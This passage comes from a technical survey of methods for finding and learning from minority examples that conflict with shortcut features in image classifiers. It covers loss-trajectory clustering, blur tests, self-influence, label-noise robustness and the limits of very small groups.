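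### The whole record of training losses

An exception that a network memorized late still had a high loss earlier in training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, use this record in a method called Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB):

1. Train a helper network until it has fitted the training data, and store every example's loss after each pass.
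2. Treat each example's losses as a list of numbers, and split the examples of each class into two clusters with *k*-means, a standard clustering method.
3. Repeat randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until both clusters of the class have the same size.
4. Train the final model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a typical majority image has losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 over five passes, and an exception has losses of 2, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The last pass alone cannot distinguish them, but the distance between the two lists of losses is about 5.2. Further training adds almost nothing to this distance, since both losses stay near zero. The helper network can therefore train to the end, which avoids the risk of stopping at the wrong time.

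*k*-means is a crude way to group these loss records, though. An exception that the network fitted quickly, with losses of 1, 0.5 and then zero, is much closer to the majority image than to the other exception. This may explain why the smaller clusters contained only 41% of the conflicting images on Waterbirds and 41% of the blond men on CelebA. They contained 29% of the conflicting images in a ten-class task with coloured digits, and 66% when the task was to tell even digits from odd.

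Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that conflicting images make up 66.5% of the enlarged Waterbirds training set and 9.4% of the enlarged CelebA set. The first figure is too high for the procedure they describe. Half of the enlarged set comes from the larger clusters, which are almost entirely majority images, so conflicting images could make up only about 52% of it. The figures may instead cover only the smaller clusters, in which case they measure the method's precision.

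TAB reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, compared with 44.9% and 34.8% for standard training. These scores are low partly because the researchers used a smaller network (ResNet-18) and only 15% of the CelebA training data. They also selected every other method's settings by average validation accuracy. Under the same rules, JTT reached 44.5% on Waterbirds and even group DRO reached only 68.5%, so the fair conclusion is that TAB gains about 11 points over standard training on Waterbirds when the groups are unknown.

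TAB has no settings of its own to tune, and it seems to do little harm when there is no shortcut. On a dataset of 200 bird species without a known shortcut, TAB's average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for standard training and 69.9% for JTT. A full run of TAB took at most 2.5 times as long as standard training on the coloured digits. Running JTT with all of its candidate settings took almost 15 times as long as TAB.

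The shape of the loss curve may also help identify minority examples. Fazla and Hashemi prove that, in their simplified model, the growth of a majority example's margin always slows at the very start of training. For a minority example, growth speeds up if the shortcut's contribution outweighs that of the core feature. If it slows instead, it slows less than for a majority example in which both features are equally strong. This is a reason to compare the curvature of the loss curves as well as their height. Plain *k*-means on the losses compares curvature only indirectly.

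### Blurring the inputs of a converged network

TAB needs a record of training, but Nilesh Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* starts from a finished network. It blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. The blur covers about a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but keeps the colours and overall layout. The idea is that the prediction should change if the network has fit the details of that one image rather than a rule shared by thousands of images.

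The test separated the Waterbirds groups clearly:

| Group | Images | Prediction changed | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 256 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 37 |

Recall for the two minority groups together was 70.4%, higher than for JTT's error set, which caught about 49% of the conflicting images. Precision was 36.6%, somewhat lower than JTT's. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling equally from four inferred groups, one for each combination of class and blur result. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

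Some of this gain probably comes from balancing the classes, because sampling equally from the four groups also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23.5 points, while accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3.2 points, from 77.8% to 81.0%. With the true groups, accuracy on landbirds on water was 89.7%. A comparison with class balancing alone would show how much the blur test adds.

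Another likely reason for the small gain on landbirds on water is imperfect precision, since most of the landbirds whose prediction changed had a land background. According to the counts above, only about 18% of the landbirds used in retraining were on water, and about 26% of the waterbirds were on land. With the true groups, both shares would have been 50%.

The blur also seems to detect more than memorization. Test accuracy on landbirds on water was 77.8%, so even if the network fitted all of these images in training, their average memorization value would be only about 0.22. Yet the blur changed the prediction for 71% of them. A better explanation is that blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the water around it, so the network may rely on the background even for a bird it had recognized rather than memorized. The test would then be useful for finding examples that conflict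 with the shortcut, but only when the shortcut is coarser than the core feature. If the shortcut were a fine texture or a small object, the same blur could remove it and change the predictions for the majority.

The evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not vary the blur strength or compare the method with others under matched conditions.

### Self-influence

Self-influence is a natural candidate for detecting memorized examples because it estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were missing from the training data. The usual estimate is

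$$g^\top H^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Researchers commonly use it to find wrong labels.

Self-influence is much less effective at finding examples that go against a shortcut than at finding mislabeled ones. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) ranked training examples by self-influence on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, BFFHQ and Waterbirds. The precision of the ranking was mostly below 25%, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it fell sharply as training went on. They attribute this to the fact that a mislabeled image contradicts what the network has learned, while a seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so other pictures of seagulls help the network classify it.

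Self-influence may also underestimate memorization once an example has been memorized. In a simple logistic model where an example has a feature that no other example shares, self-influence through that feature is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct label. At $p = 0.99$, the estimate is only 1% of its value at $p = 0.5$, and it approaches zero as the fit becomes perfect, even though the true memorization value can stay close to 1.

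This is compatible with the finding by Bayat and colleagues that Waterbirds minorities have higher self-influence after standard training. Their estimates combined several copies of the network saved during training. Also, when majority images outnumber minority images 19 to 1, selecting images by self-influence can still have poor precision even if the minority average is higher.

Jung and colleagues therefore compute self-influence on a network that has not yet memorized much, trained for only five passes with generalized cross-entropy, the loss that favours easy examples. This version, called bias-conditioned self-influence, had higher precision than ordinary self-influence on all the datasets they compared. They take the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class from each of three networks and keep only the examples that appear in all three sets. Keeping only these shared examples raised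 precision by about 16% on average. They then correct an existing model by briefly finetuning it on these examples and a sample of the remaining data.

On Waterbirds, the finetuning raised a standard model's worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%. It also improved models already trained with other methods to resist shortcuts, in one case from 74.7% to 89.7%. On BFFHQ, where conflicting images are much rarer, a standard model gained just 2.5 points.

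Like early stopping, this method avoids memorized examples instead of detecting them. Its setting of five passes needs less careful tuning than JTT's stopping time. In one test, final accuracy varied little between 3 and 11 passes and was worse only after a single pass. Selecting a fixed 100 examples per class can be a problem for small groups. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, so at least 44 of the first 100 waterbirds that each network selects must come from the majority.

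### How the signals compare

The methods differ greatly in what they cost and what someone has to choose in advance. The last column gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when no group labels were used:

| Method | Work needed to find the examples | What has to be set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | About one standard training run per setting tried | Training settings, chosen by counting changed labels | 88.1% |
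| Learning to Split with group DRO | Up to about 50 training runs | Assumed split of 75/25, early-stopping rule | 86.1% |
| Memorization-aware training | The same as XRM | XRM's settings and the sharpness of its predictions | 88.1% |
| TAB | One full training run, with all losses stored | Nothing beyond ordinary training | 55.9% |
| Blur test | Two predictions per image with a finished network | Type and strength of the blur | 80.8% |
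| Bias-conditioned self-influence | Three runs of five passes | Stopping time, examples per class, weight of remaining data | 87.6% |

The accuracies come from different experiments, and TAB's comes from a smaller network, so they don't reliably show which signal is best. Among the signals that don't depend on stopping training early, XRM has the strongest evidence, with results on several image and text datasets. It also has a way to choose its settings. The blur test takes far less computation for anyone who already has a trained network, but it is much less certain to work.

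None of these signals cleanly separates a memorized minority from examples that are merely unusual. A held-out mistake means only that the network could not predict the label from the other examples. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10 photographs, the planes it misclassified were less typical, in various ways, than the planes against blue sky that it classified correctly. The formula for changing labels protects uncertain examples only briefly. If a held-out prediction stays wrong at 55% confidence, the chance of a change is 10% at each step, so the chance of at least one change over 20 steps is 88%.

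Learning to Split has some protection because the Splitter looks for patterns across examples, but it also put more than 99% of deliberately mislabelled digits in the testing part when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. TAB would probably put any image that the network learns slowly in the smaller cluster, whatever the reason. On Waterbirds, the blur test marked 169 minority images and 293 majority images.

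The clearest evidence that a signal ranks examples by how strongly they conflict with the shortcut comes from bias-conditioned self-influence. On BFFHQ, where most young faces are women and most old faces are men, boys and very elderly women scored highest, and faces of borderline age scored lower. The comparison covers only a few example images, from a network trained for five epochs, before it had memorized much of its data.

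## What changes when a minority group has only a handful of examples?

Waterbirds has 240 images that conflict with the shortcut, and its smallest group has 56. If a dataset of 5,000 images had only five such exceptions, a method based on a model's mistakes would have to find the five, tell them apart from images with wrong labels, and train a final model that learns something general from them. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

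### Finding the examples

Even a very good identification model produces an error set with low precision when the group is tiny. The table applies the earlier precision formula to a model that misclassifies every exception and only 1% of the other images. The last column is the exceptions' share of the final model's training data when each error appears 100 times.

| Exceptions among 5,000 images | Other errors | Precision | Share for final model |
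|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 48 | 83% | 72% |
| 100 | 49 | 67% | 51% |
| 25 | 50 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 50 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 1% |

Recall is perfect in every row, but five exceptions end up with about the same share after reweighting as 240 exceptions have without it. A larger upweight factor barely helps, because the share can't exceed the precision of 9%. The model would have to misclassify only one in a thousand of the other images to reach a precision of 50%.

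A tiny group is also easier to memorize. In the earlier max-margin illustration, 240 memorized exceptions added 0.096 to the classifier's squared norm, and five would add 0.002, though the minimum-norm theorem doesn't cover groups this small. Five exceptions also do little to change the weights that all images share. If the network gives 99% probability to the shortcut's label, 240 exceptions produce 83% of the total gradient on its outputs, while five produce 9%.

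One advantage of having few exceptions is that they do little to pull the identification model away from the shortcut. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how accurately the biased network from *Learning from Failure* could predict the shortcut value of an image. Its accuracy was 77.4% when 0.5% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut, and 55.6% when 5% did. A model trained on fewer exceptions should therefore misclassify a larger share of them, as long as training stops before the model memorizes them.

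### Which remedies keep their recall

Early stopping can still catch all five exceptions, but choosing the stopping time becomes close to guesswork. With five validation examples from the group, measured accuracy moves in steps of 20 points. Suppose one final model is right on 80% of the group and another on 60%, and their errors are independent. The better model then scores higher on the five examples only 64% of the time, ties 21% of the time and scores lower 14% of the time. JTT's performance on Waterbirds is consistent with this. Its worst-group accuracy fell by about 11 points when it used a smaller validation set with roughly seven waterbirds on land.

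A strong penalty also keeps its recall when there are only a few exceptions. In the earlier calculation, keeping a single exception misclassified took a slightly weaker penalty than keeping 240 misclassified. Choosing the penalty's strength without group labels is harder. The rule in FACTS favours the penalty that gives the highest variance in the probability of the correct label. For a class of 1,000 images with five exceptions, a model that misclassifies exactly those five has a variance of about 0.005. A model that also misclassifies 50 ordinary images has a variance ten times higher, so the rule would favour the second model's penalty.

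Held-out predictions are the most likely to give high recall. If XRM splits five exceptions at random between its two networks, the network that classifies a held-out exception has trained on only two of the other four, on average. That is too few to learn much about the group, so the network should misclassify the exception unless it has learned the core feature from the majority.

The drawback is lower precision. If 3% of the majority images also produce held-out errors, they add 150 false positives, and precision is about 3%. At the rates found on Waterbirds, the perturbation test would be even less precise, flagging about 320 majority images along with three or four of the exceptions.

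With so few examples, recall also depends heavily on luck. Lee and colleagues' filter removed 76% of the conflicting images in BFFHQ. If it caught each of five minority examples independently at that rate, it would catch all five about a quarter of the time.

### Telling exceptions from wrong labels

Wrong labels are a greater danger to a tiny group than to a large one. If 1% of the 5,000 labels are wrong, there are 50 mislabeled images alongside the five exceptions. A model that follows the shortcut perfectly misclassifies all 55, and a large network that keeps training memorizes them all. You et al. likewise describe both minority examples and mislabeled ones as atypical.

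Extra weight on the error set then harms the final model. If the set contains ten forest landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds for each real waterbird in a forest, ten times as much of the extra weight trains the model to call landbirds waterbirds as trains it to recognize waterbirds on land.

Jo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by flipping Waterbirds training labels at random. A noise rate of 10% sounds moderate, but it turns about 350 landbirds on land into "waterbirds" and leaves only about 50 correctly labeled waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy came out as follows:

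| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

AFR retrains a network's last layer with extra weight on examples the network handles badly. KNN-RAD first corrects the labels using those of similar images, then retrains the last layer.

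POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, doesn't use the model's errors at all. For the noise experiment, it takes a set of validation images with known groups in which each class has equal numbers of shortcut-following and conflicting images. Within each class, it computes the cheapest way to transport the training images onto these reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between the features of a pretrained network. Each training image gets a score $f_i$ for how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Its weight in training is then proportional to

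$$\exp(-f_i/\tau),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. A landbird with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight.

KNN-RAD's correction breaks down when wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two small Waterbirds groups. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER's fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. At 60%, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land have the wrong label, so even a vote among waterbirds on land would usually give the wrong label.

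POTER's robustness comes from its clean validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Someone with five training examples of a group is unlikely to have 133 clean, group-labeled examples elsewhere, and if they did, they could train on them directly.

### Methods designed for noisy labels

Methods that correct wrong labels can erase a small minority. In *CrossSplit* (Kim, Baratin and colleagues, 2023), two networks train on separate halves of the data and correct each other's labels. Each training label becomes a mixture of the original label $y_i$ and the other network's prediction $\hat y_i$:

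$$s_i = \beta_i\, \hat y_i + (1-\beta_i)\, y_i, \qquad \beta_i = \gamma(D_i - 0.5) + 0.5.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how strongly the prediction disagrees with the label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each class. $\gamma$ controls the size of the correction. If $\gamma = 0.6$, for example, the example with the strongest disagreement gets $\beta_i = 0.8$. If that example is a real waterbird in a forest and the other network relies on the background, its new label is 80% "landbird".

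XRM also changes labels, but only to flag exceptions. In CrossSplit, the changed labels are the ones the model learns from.

Kim and colleagues call separating mislabeled from inherently difficult examples a notoriously challenging problem. Their soft labels are meant to avoid an all-or-nothing decision, and in their experiments on standard image datasets, CrossSplit reduced memorization of wrong labels. With 90% wrong labels, it fitted fewer of the correctly labeled images than a competing method but had higher test accuracy. That tradeoff is worthwhile for average accuracy, but the average wouldn't reveal a failure to fit five correctly labeled exceptions.

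*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) tries to separate the two kinds of examples by selecting those the model is uncertain about. This plausibly works because a landbird in a forest looks like an ordinary landbird whatever its label, so the model is confident about it, while a waterbird in a forest gives the model conflicting evidence. But a model that has learned only the background is equally confident about both. Jo and colleagues add that the method requires two full rounds of training and tends to do worse on clean data.

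SelecMix blends pairs of images without trying to separate exceptions from mislabeled images. The images in each pair have either the same label but different shortcut features, or different labels but similar shortcut features. The blend keeps the label of the image more likely to be an exception, and that image makes up at least half of it. Hwang and colleagues replaced between 0.5% and 5% of labels with random ones on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where 1% of the images conflicted with the shortcut. At the highest level, wrong labels outnumbered exceptions by more than four to one. SelecMix stayed more accurate than the methods they compared it with, and they tentatively attribute this to the general robustness of blended images.

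Telling an exception from a wrong label depends on what a model can learn from the rest of the data. If a model has learned to recognize bills and feet from the waterbirds on water, those features can confirm that the bird in the forest is a waterbird. If an exception resembles nothing else in the data, its label could be right or wrong, and no computation on the training set can determine which, so someone has to look at the picture.

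### Learning from the examples once found

Suppose a method finds only the five exceptions and repeats each one 100 times. Those five pictures then make up 9% of the final model's training data, and the final model can memorize them just as the identification model would have.

Zhao and colleagues tracked this process using true group labels. When both groups had equal total weight, they contributed similar amounts to the gradient at first, and accuracy on balanced test data rose quickly. The network soon memorized the conflicting images because there were so few of them. The majority then dominated the gradient again, and accuracy declined. This happened on a version of Colored MNIST where about 2% of the images, or roughly 1,200, conflicted with the shortcut, so the problem doesn't require a tiny group.

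Their remedy, gradient alignment, multiplies the majority's loss in each batch by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{conflicting}} (1-p_j)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{majority}} (1-p_i)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $\gamma$ is a constant near 1. For example, a batch might have five conflicting images at $p = 0.5$ and 250 majority images at $p = 0.99$. Both sums are then 2.5, and with $\gamma = 1$ the majority keeps its full weight. Once the network has memorized the five and they reach $p = 0.99$, the majority's weight drops to 0.02.

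With true groups, this nearly eliminated the decline:

| Training | Colored MNIST, best | Last pass | Waterbirds, best | Last pass | CelebA, best | Last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 87.9% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 78.8% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Gradient alignment | 89.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

These are average accuracies on balanced test data from Zhao and colleagues' adapted versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Gradient alignment stops the majority from dominating training again, but it can't add information that the exceptions don't contain. It also needs exceptions in each batch. If only five of 5,000 images are exceptions, about 77% of random batches of 256 contain none. For those batches, the formula as written gives the majority a weight of zero, so the network learns nothing from them.

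Blending images makes memorization harder because the exceptions keep appearing in new forms. Arora and Mazumder, in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, blend each likely exception with a majority image of the same class. They tested this on small training sets, including 3,000 images from Colored MNIST. With 1% conflicting, that leaves about 30 exceptions, or three per digit:

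| Exceptions among 3,000 | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | Blended exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.5% | 43.7% | 48.9% |
| 60 | 43.7% | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| 150 | 58.7% | 68.8% | 74.6% |

The choice of images to blend matters. With 150 exceptions, ordinary mixup, which blends random pairs of images and their labels, reached only 53.4%. Hwang and colleagues also found that it often lowered accuracy.

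Identifying minority examples precisely seems to matter less when there are only a handful. On Colored MNIST, Arora and Mazumder treated the highest-weighted 5% of each batch as likely exceptions, so when only 1% of images were real exceptions, at least four in five of those selected were not. Their blending method still beat the other methods by about five points. It also did best on small versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, but there they first trained their own network to recognize rotated images, which may explain part of the gain.

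### What a few examples can teach

Five examples contain limited information, however well a method avoids memorizing them. Waterbirds groups 17 kinds of bird under "waterbird", including pelicans, gulls and puffins. Five waterbirds on land can show at most five of these kinds. If one kind makes up a fifth of the group, five random examples have a 33% chance of missing it. With 56 examples, the chance is about four in a million.

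*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. For classifiers that make few assumptions about the form of the true rule, no algorithm can do better in the worst case than undersampling, another name for the subsampling described earlier. The surplus majority examples are then of no use for the minority. With five examples in the smallest of four groups, undersampling leaves 20 images in total.

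The theorem allows an algorithm to do better in two cases, when the training and test distributions overlap strongly or when the algorithm uses additional structure in how they differ. Waterbirds arguably has such structure, because a pelican looks the same in front of a forest as in front of the sea. A network that can separate the bird from its background can learn about waterbirds on land from the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Pretrained features may provide some of this ability. Even so, Chatterji and colleagues found that the number of minority samples limited the test accuracy of robust neural networks in a case study where the class proportions shifted.

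Feldman's 2019 paper gives another reason not to prevent memorization entirely. In his model, data come from many subpopulations, most of them rare. A subpopulation that appears once among $n$ training examples may make up about $1/n$ of all future data, and that one example is the only evidence of how to label it. A model that does not fit the example will probably misclassify future members of the subpopulation too.

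Misclassifying five minority examples among 5,000 lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, but it could reduce the group's accuracy to zero. The argument applies when the minority examples need their own rule. If the core feature that works for the majority also works for them, the model can classify them without memorizing anything.

Language models also handle noise better than rarity. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Tänzer, Ruder and Rei reported that wrong labels hardly affected the training of models such as BERT, but that they largely failed to recognize rare types of names after seeing only a few examples.

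Newer results from Jo and colleagues are partly consistent with earlier findings on label noise. When 30% of the CivilComments training labels were flipped, BERT's worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% with AFR, but from 69.0% to 50.1% with Group DRO, so the training method matters too. These experiments don't test the effect of rarity, because even the smallest of the 16 groups has about 1,000 training comments.

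### Sweeps over the share of exceptions

Researchers usually study scarcity by varying the percentage of conflicting examples. The table's results for the first two datasets come from Hwang and colleagues, and those for BFFHQ come from Lee and colleagues. The last column shows results for SelecMix on the first two datasets and for *Learning from Failure* with BiasEnsemble on BFFHQ. The counts assume full training sets of about 60,000, 50,000 and 19,200 images, so they are somewhat too high wherever researchers set images aside for validation.

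| Dataset | Share | Exceptions | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 300 | 35.7% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| | 1% | 600 | 50.5% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| | 2% | 1,200 | 65.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| | 5% | 3,000 | 82.1% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 250 | 23.3% | 29.4% | 38.1% |
| | 1% | 500 | 26.1% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| | 2% | 1,000 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
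| | 5% | 2,500 | 42.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 96 | 55.6% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| | 1% | 192 | 61.0% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| | 2% | 384 | 69.0% | 73.1% | 80.3% |
| | 5% | 960 | 82.9% | 79.8% | 85.5% |

Every method gets worse as exceptions become scarcer. JTT gains little over standard training on the photographs, even though Hwang and colleagues tuned its stopping time and upweight factor. It improved by only 2.5 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting examples and 2.2 points on BFFHQ with 0.5%, compared with 11.8 points on Colored MNIST with 1%.

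Even the hardest of these settings has 96 exceptions, so none of them tests a minority with only a handful of examples. Colored MNIST does have about three images per group, because its 300 exceptions are spread over ten digits and nine unusual colours. But these groups share digit shapes, so a model can use green 3s to learn to recognise blue 3s. The reported figure is also an average over all groups, and the result for a single isolated group of three images could be much worse.

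Percentages hide the effect of absolute numbers. Arora and Mazumder trained on one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same 5% share of exceptions but two different dataset sizes:

| Method | 5,000 images, 250 exceptions | 50,000 images, 2,500 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.8% | 41.3% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 32.2% | 58.8% |
| Blended exceptions | 41.2% | 62.3% |

*Learning from Failure* improves on standard training by 17.5 points with 2,500 exceptions but by only 1.4 points with 250. The smaller dataset also has fewer majority images, but a comparison across experiments suggests this isn't the main reason for the smaller gain. With about 250 exceptions among 50,000 images, Hwang and colleagues measured 23.3% for standard training and 29.4% for *Learning from Failure*. Both figures are lower than those for 250 exceptions among 5,000 images.

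On Colored MNIST, standard training reached 58.7% accuracy with 150 exceptions among 3,000 images, and 35.7% with about 300 exceptions among 60,000. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training setups differ, but Hwang and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during training, which should favour the larger datasets. The pattern fits both the minimum-norm argument and the result on undersampling. Extra majority images do little to improve accuracy on the minority and can make the model more likely to rely on the shortcut.

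### Do these benchmarks resemble real data?

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that such benchmarks exaggerate how strong shortcuts are and how many examples contain one. They measure a feature's strength by how much the distribution of labels changes when the feature is present. Prevalence is the share of examples with at least one feature above a chosen strength. With a low threshold, prevalence was 1 in the benchmarks, but 0.08 in COCO, a collection of photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants.

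There is also a proof that both values of a two-valued shortcut can be strong predictors only if the shortcut and the label are about equally common. Waterbirds satisfies this by design, with 23% waterbirds and 26% water backgrounds. In CelebA, which consists of real photographs, 15% of the training images show blond hair but 58% show women.

When few images contain the shortcut, even fewer conflict with it. If 8% of 5,000 images contain the shortcut and 95% of those follow it, only 20 conflict with it. A 1% error rate on the rest adds about 50 errors, so at most 29% of the misclassified images come from this group of 20. The model can also learn the core feature from the 4,600 images without the shortcut, so after standard training it may already classify many of the 20 correctly.

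Kuang and colleagues found that methods built for the benchmarks can do serious damage on such data. They varied the shortcut on Colored MNIST and measured average accuracy on balanced test data:

| Shortcut in the training data | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | *Learning from Failure* with shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in all images | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
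| Weak, in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

The biased network learns to classify the images that lack the shortcut correctly, so the final network gives them little weight and loses most of its useful data. Kuang and colleagues propose shuffling patches of each image when training the biased network (last column). This destroys shapes but keeps colours, so the network can learn little except the shortcut. Shuffling repairs nearly all of the damage, but it still does slightly worse than standard training on the last three kinds of data.

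Other experiments show that the damage also occurs in other setups. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, Hwang and colleagues found that *Learning from Failure* did worse than standard training on all four tasks, by 6 to 11 points. The evidence about real data is thinner, since COCO and COMPAS are only two examples. Standard training also has low worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which shows that shortcuts can do severe damage in real photographs.

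### What a practitioner can do

The most useful step is to find more examples of the group, and checking only the images a model misclassifies can make the search much faster. If one image in 1,000 is an exception, finding one takes about 1,000 random checks. Suppose a shortcut-reliant model classifies new images with known class labels and misclassifies every exception and 3% of the rest. About one in 31 of its mistakes is then an exception. Finding 56 exceptions, the size of the smallest group in Waterbirds, would take about 1,700 checks but would require a pool of about 56,000 new images.

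Checking by hand also solves the problem of wrong labels. An error set of 55 images with 9% precision is poor training data, but one person can check it in an hour. The reviewer can correct wrong labels, mark real exceptions and notice what those exceptions have in common.

To choose what to inspect, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show the shortcut, then looks for classes where accuracy is lower on the images that show it most. In ImageNet, these classes often had labeling problems. In classes where accuracy was more than 20 points lower, 42% of the images with the strongest shortcut contained several objects, compared with 14% of validation images overall.

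If the shortcut is known, it may be possible to create examples by pasting the object onto other backgrounds, as in Waterbirds. This adds variety to the backgrounds but not to the birds.

Sometimes more examples are not available, and nobody can assess how well the model performs on the group. If a model classifies four of five test examples correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 28% to 99%. Even if it classifies all five correctly, the interval still extends down to 48%. Estimating an accuracy of around 80% to within ten points takes about 60 test examples, and to within five points about 250. A report on the model should therefore give the number of test examples and the interval for each group, and say when the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.
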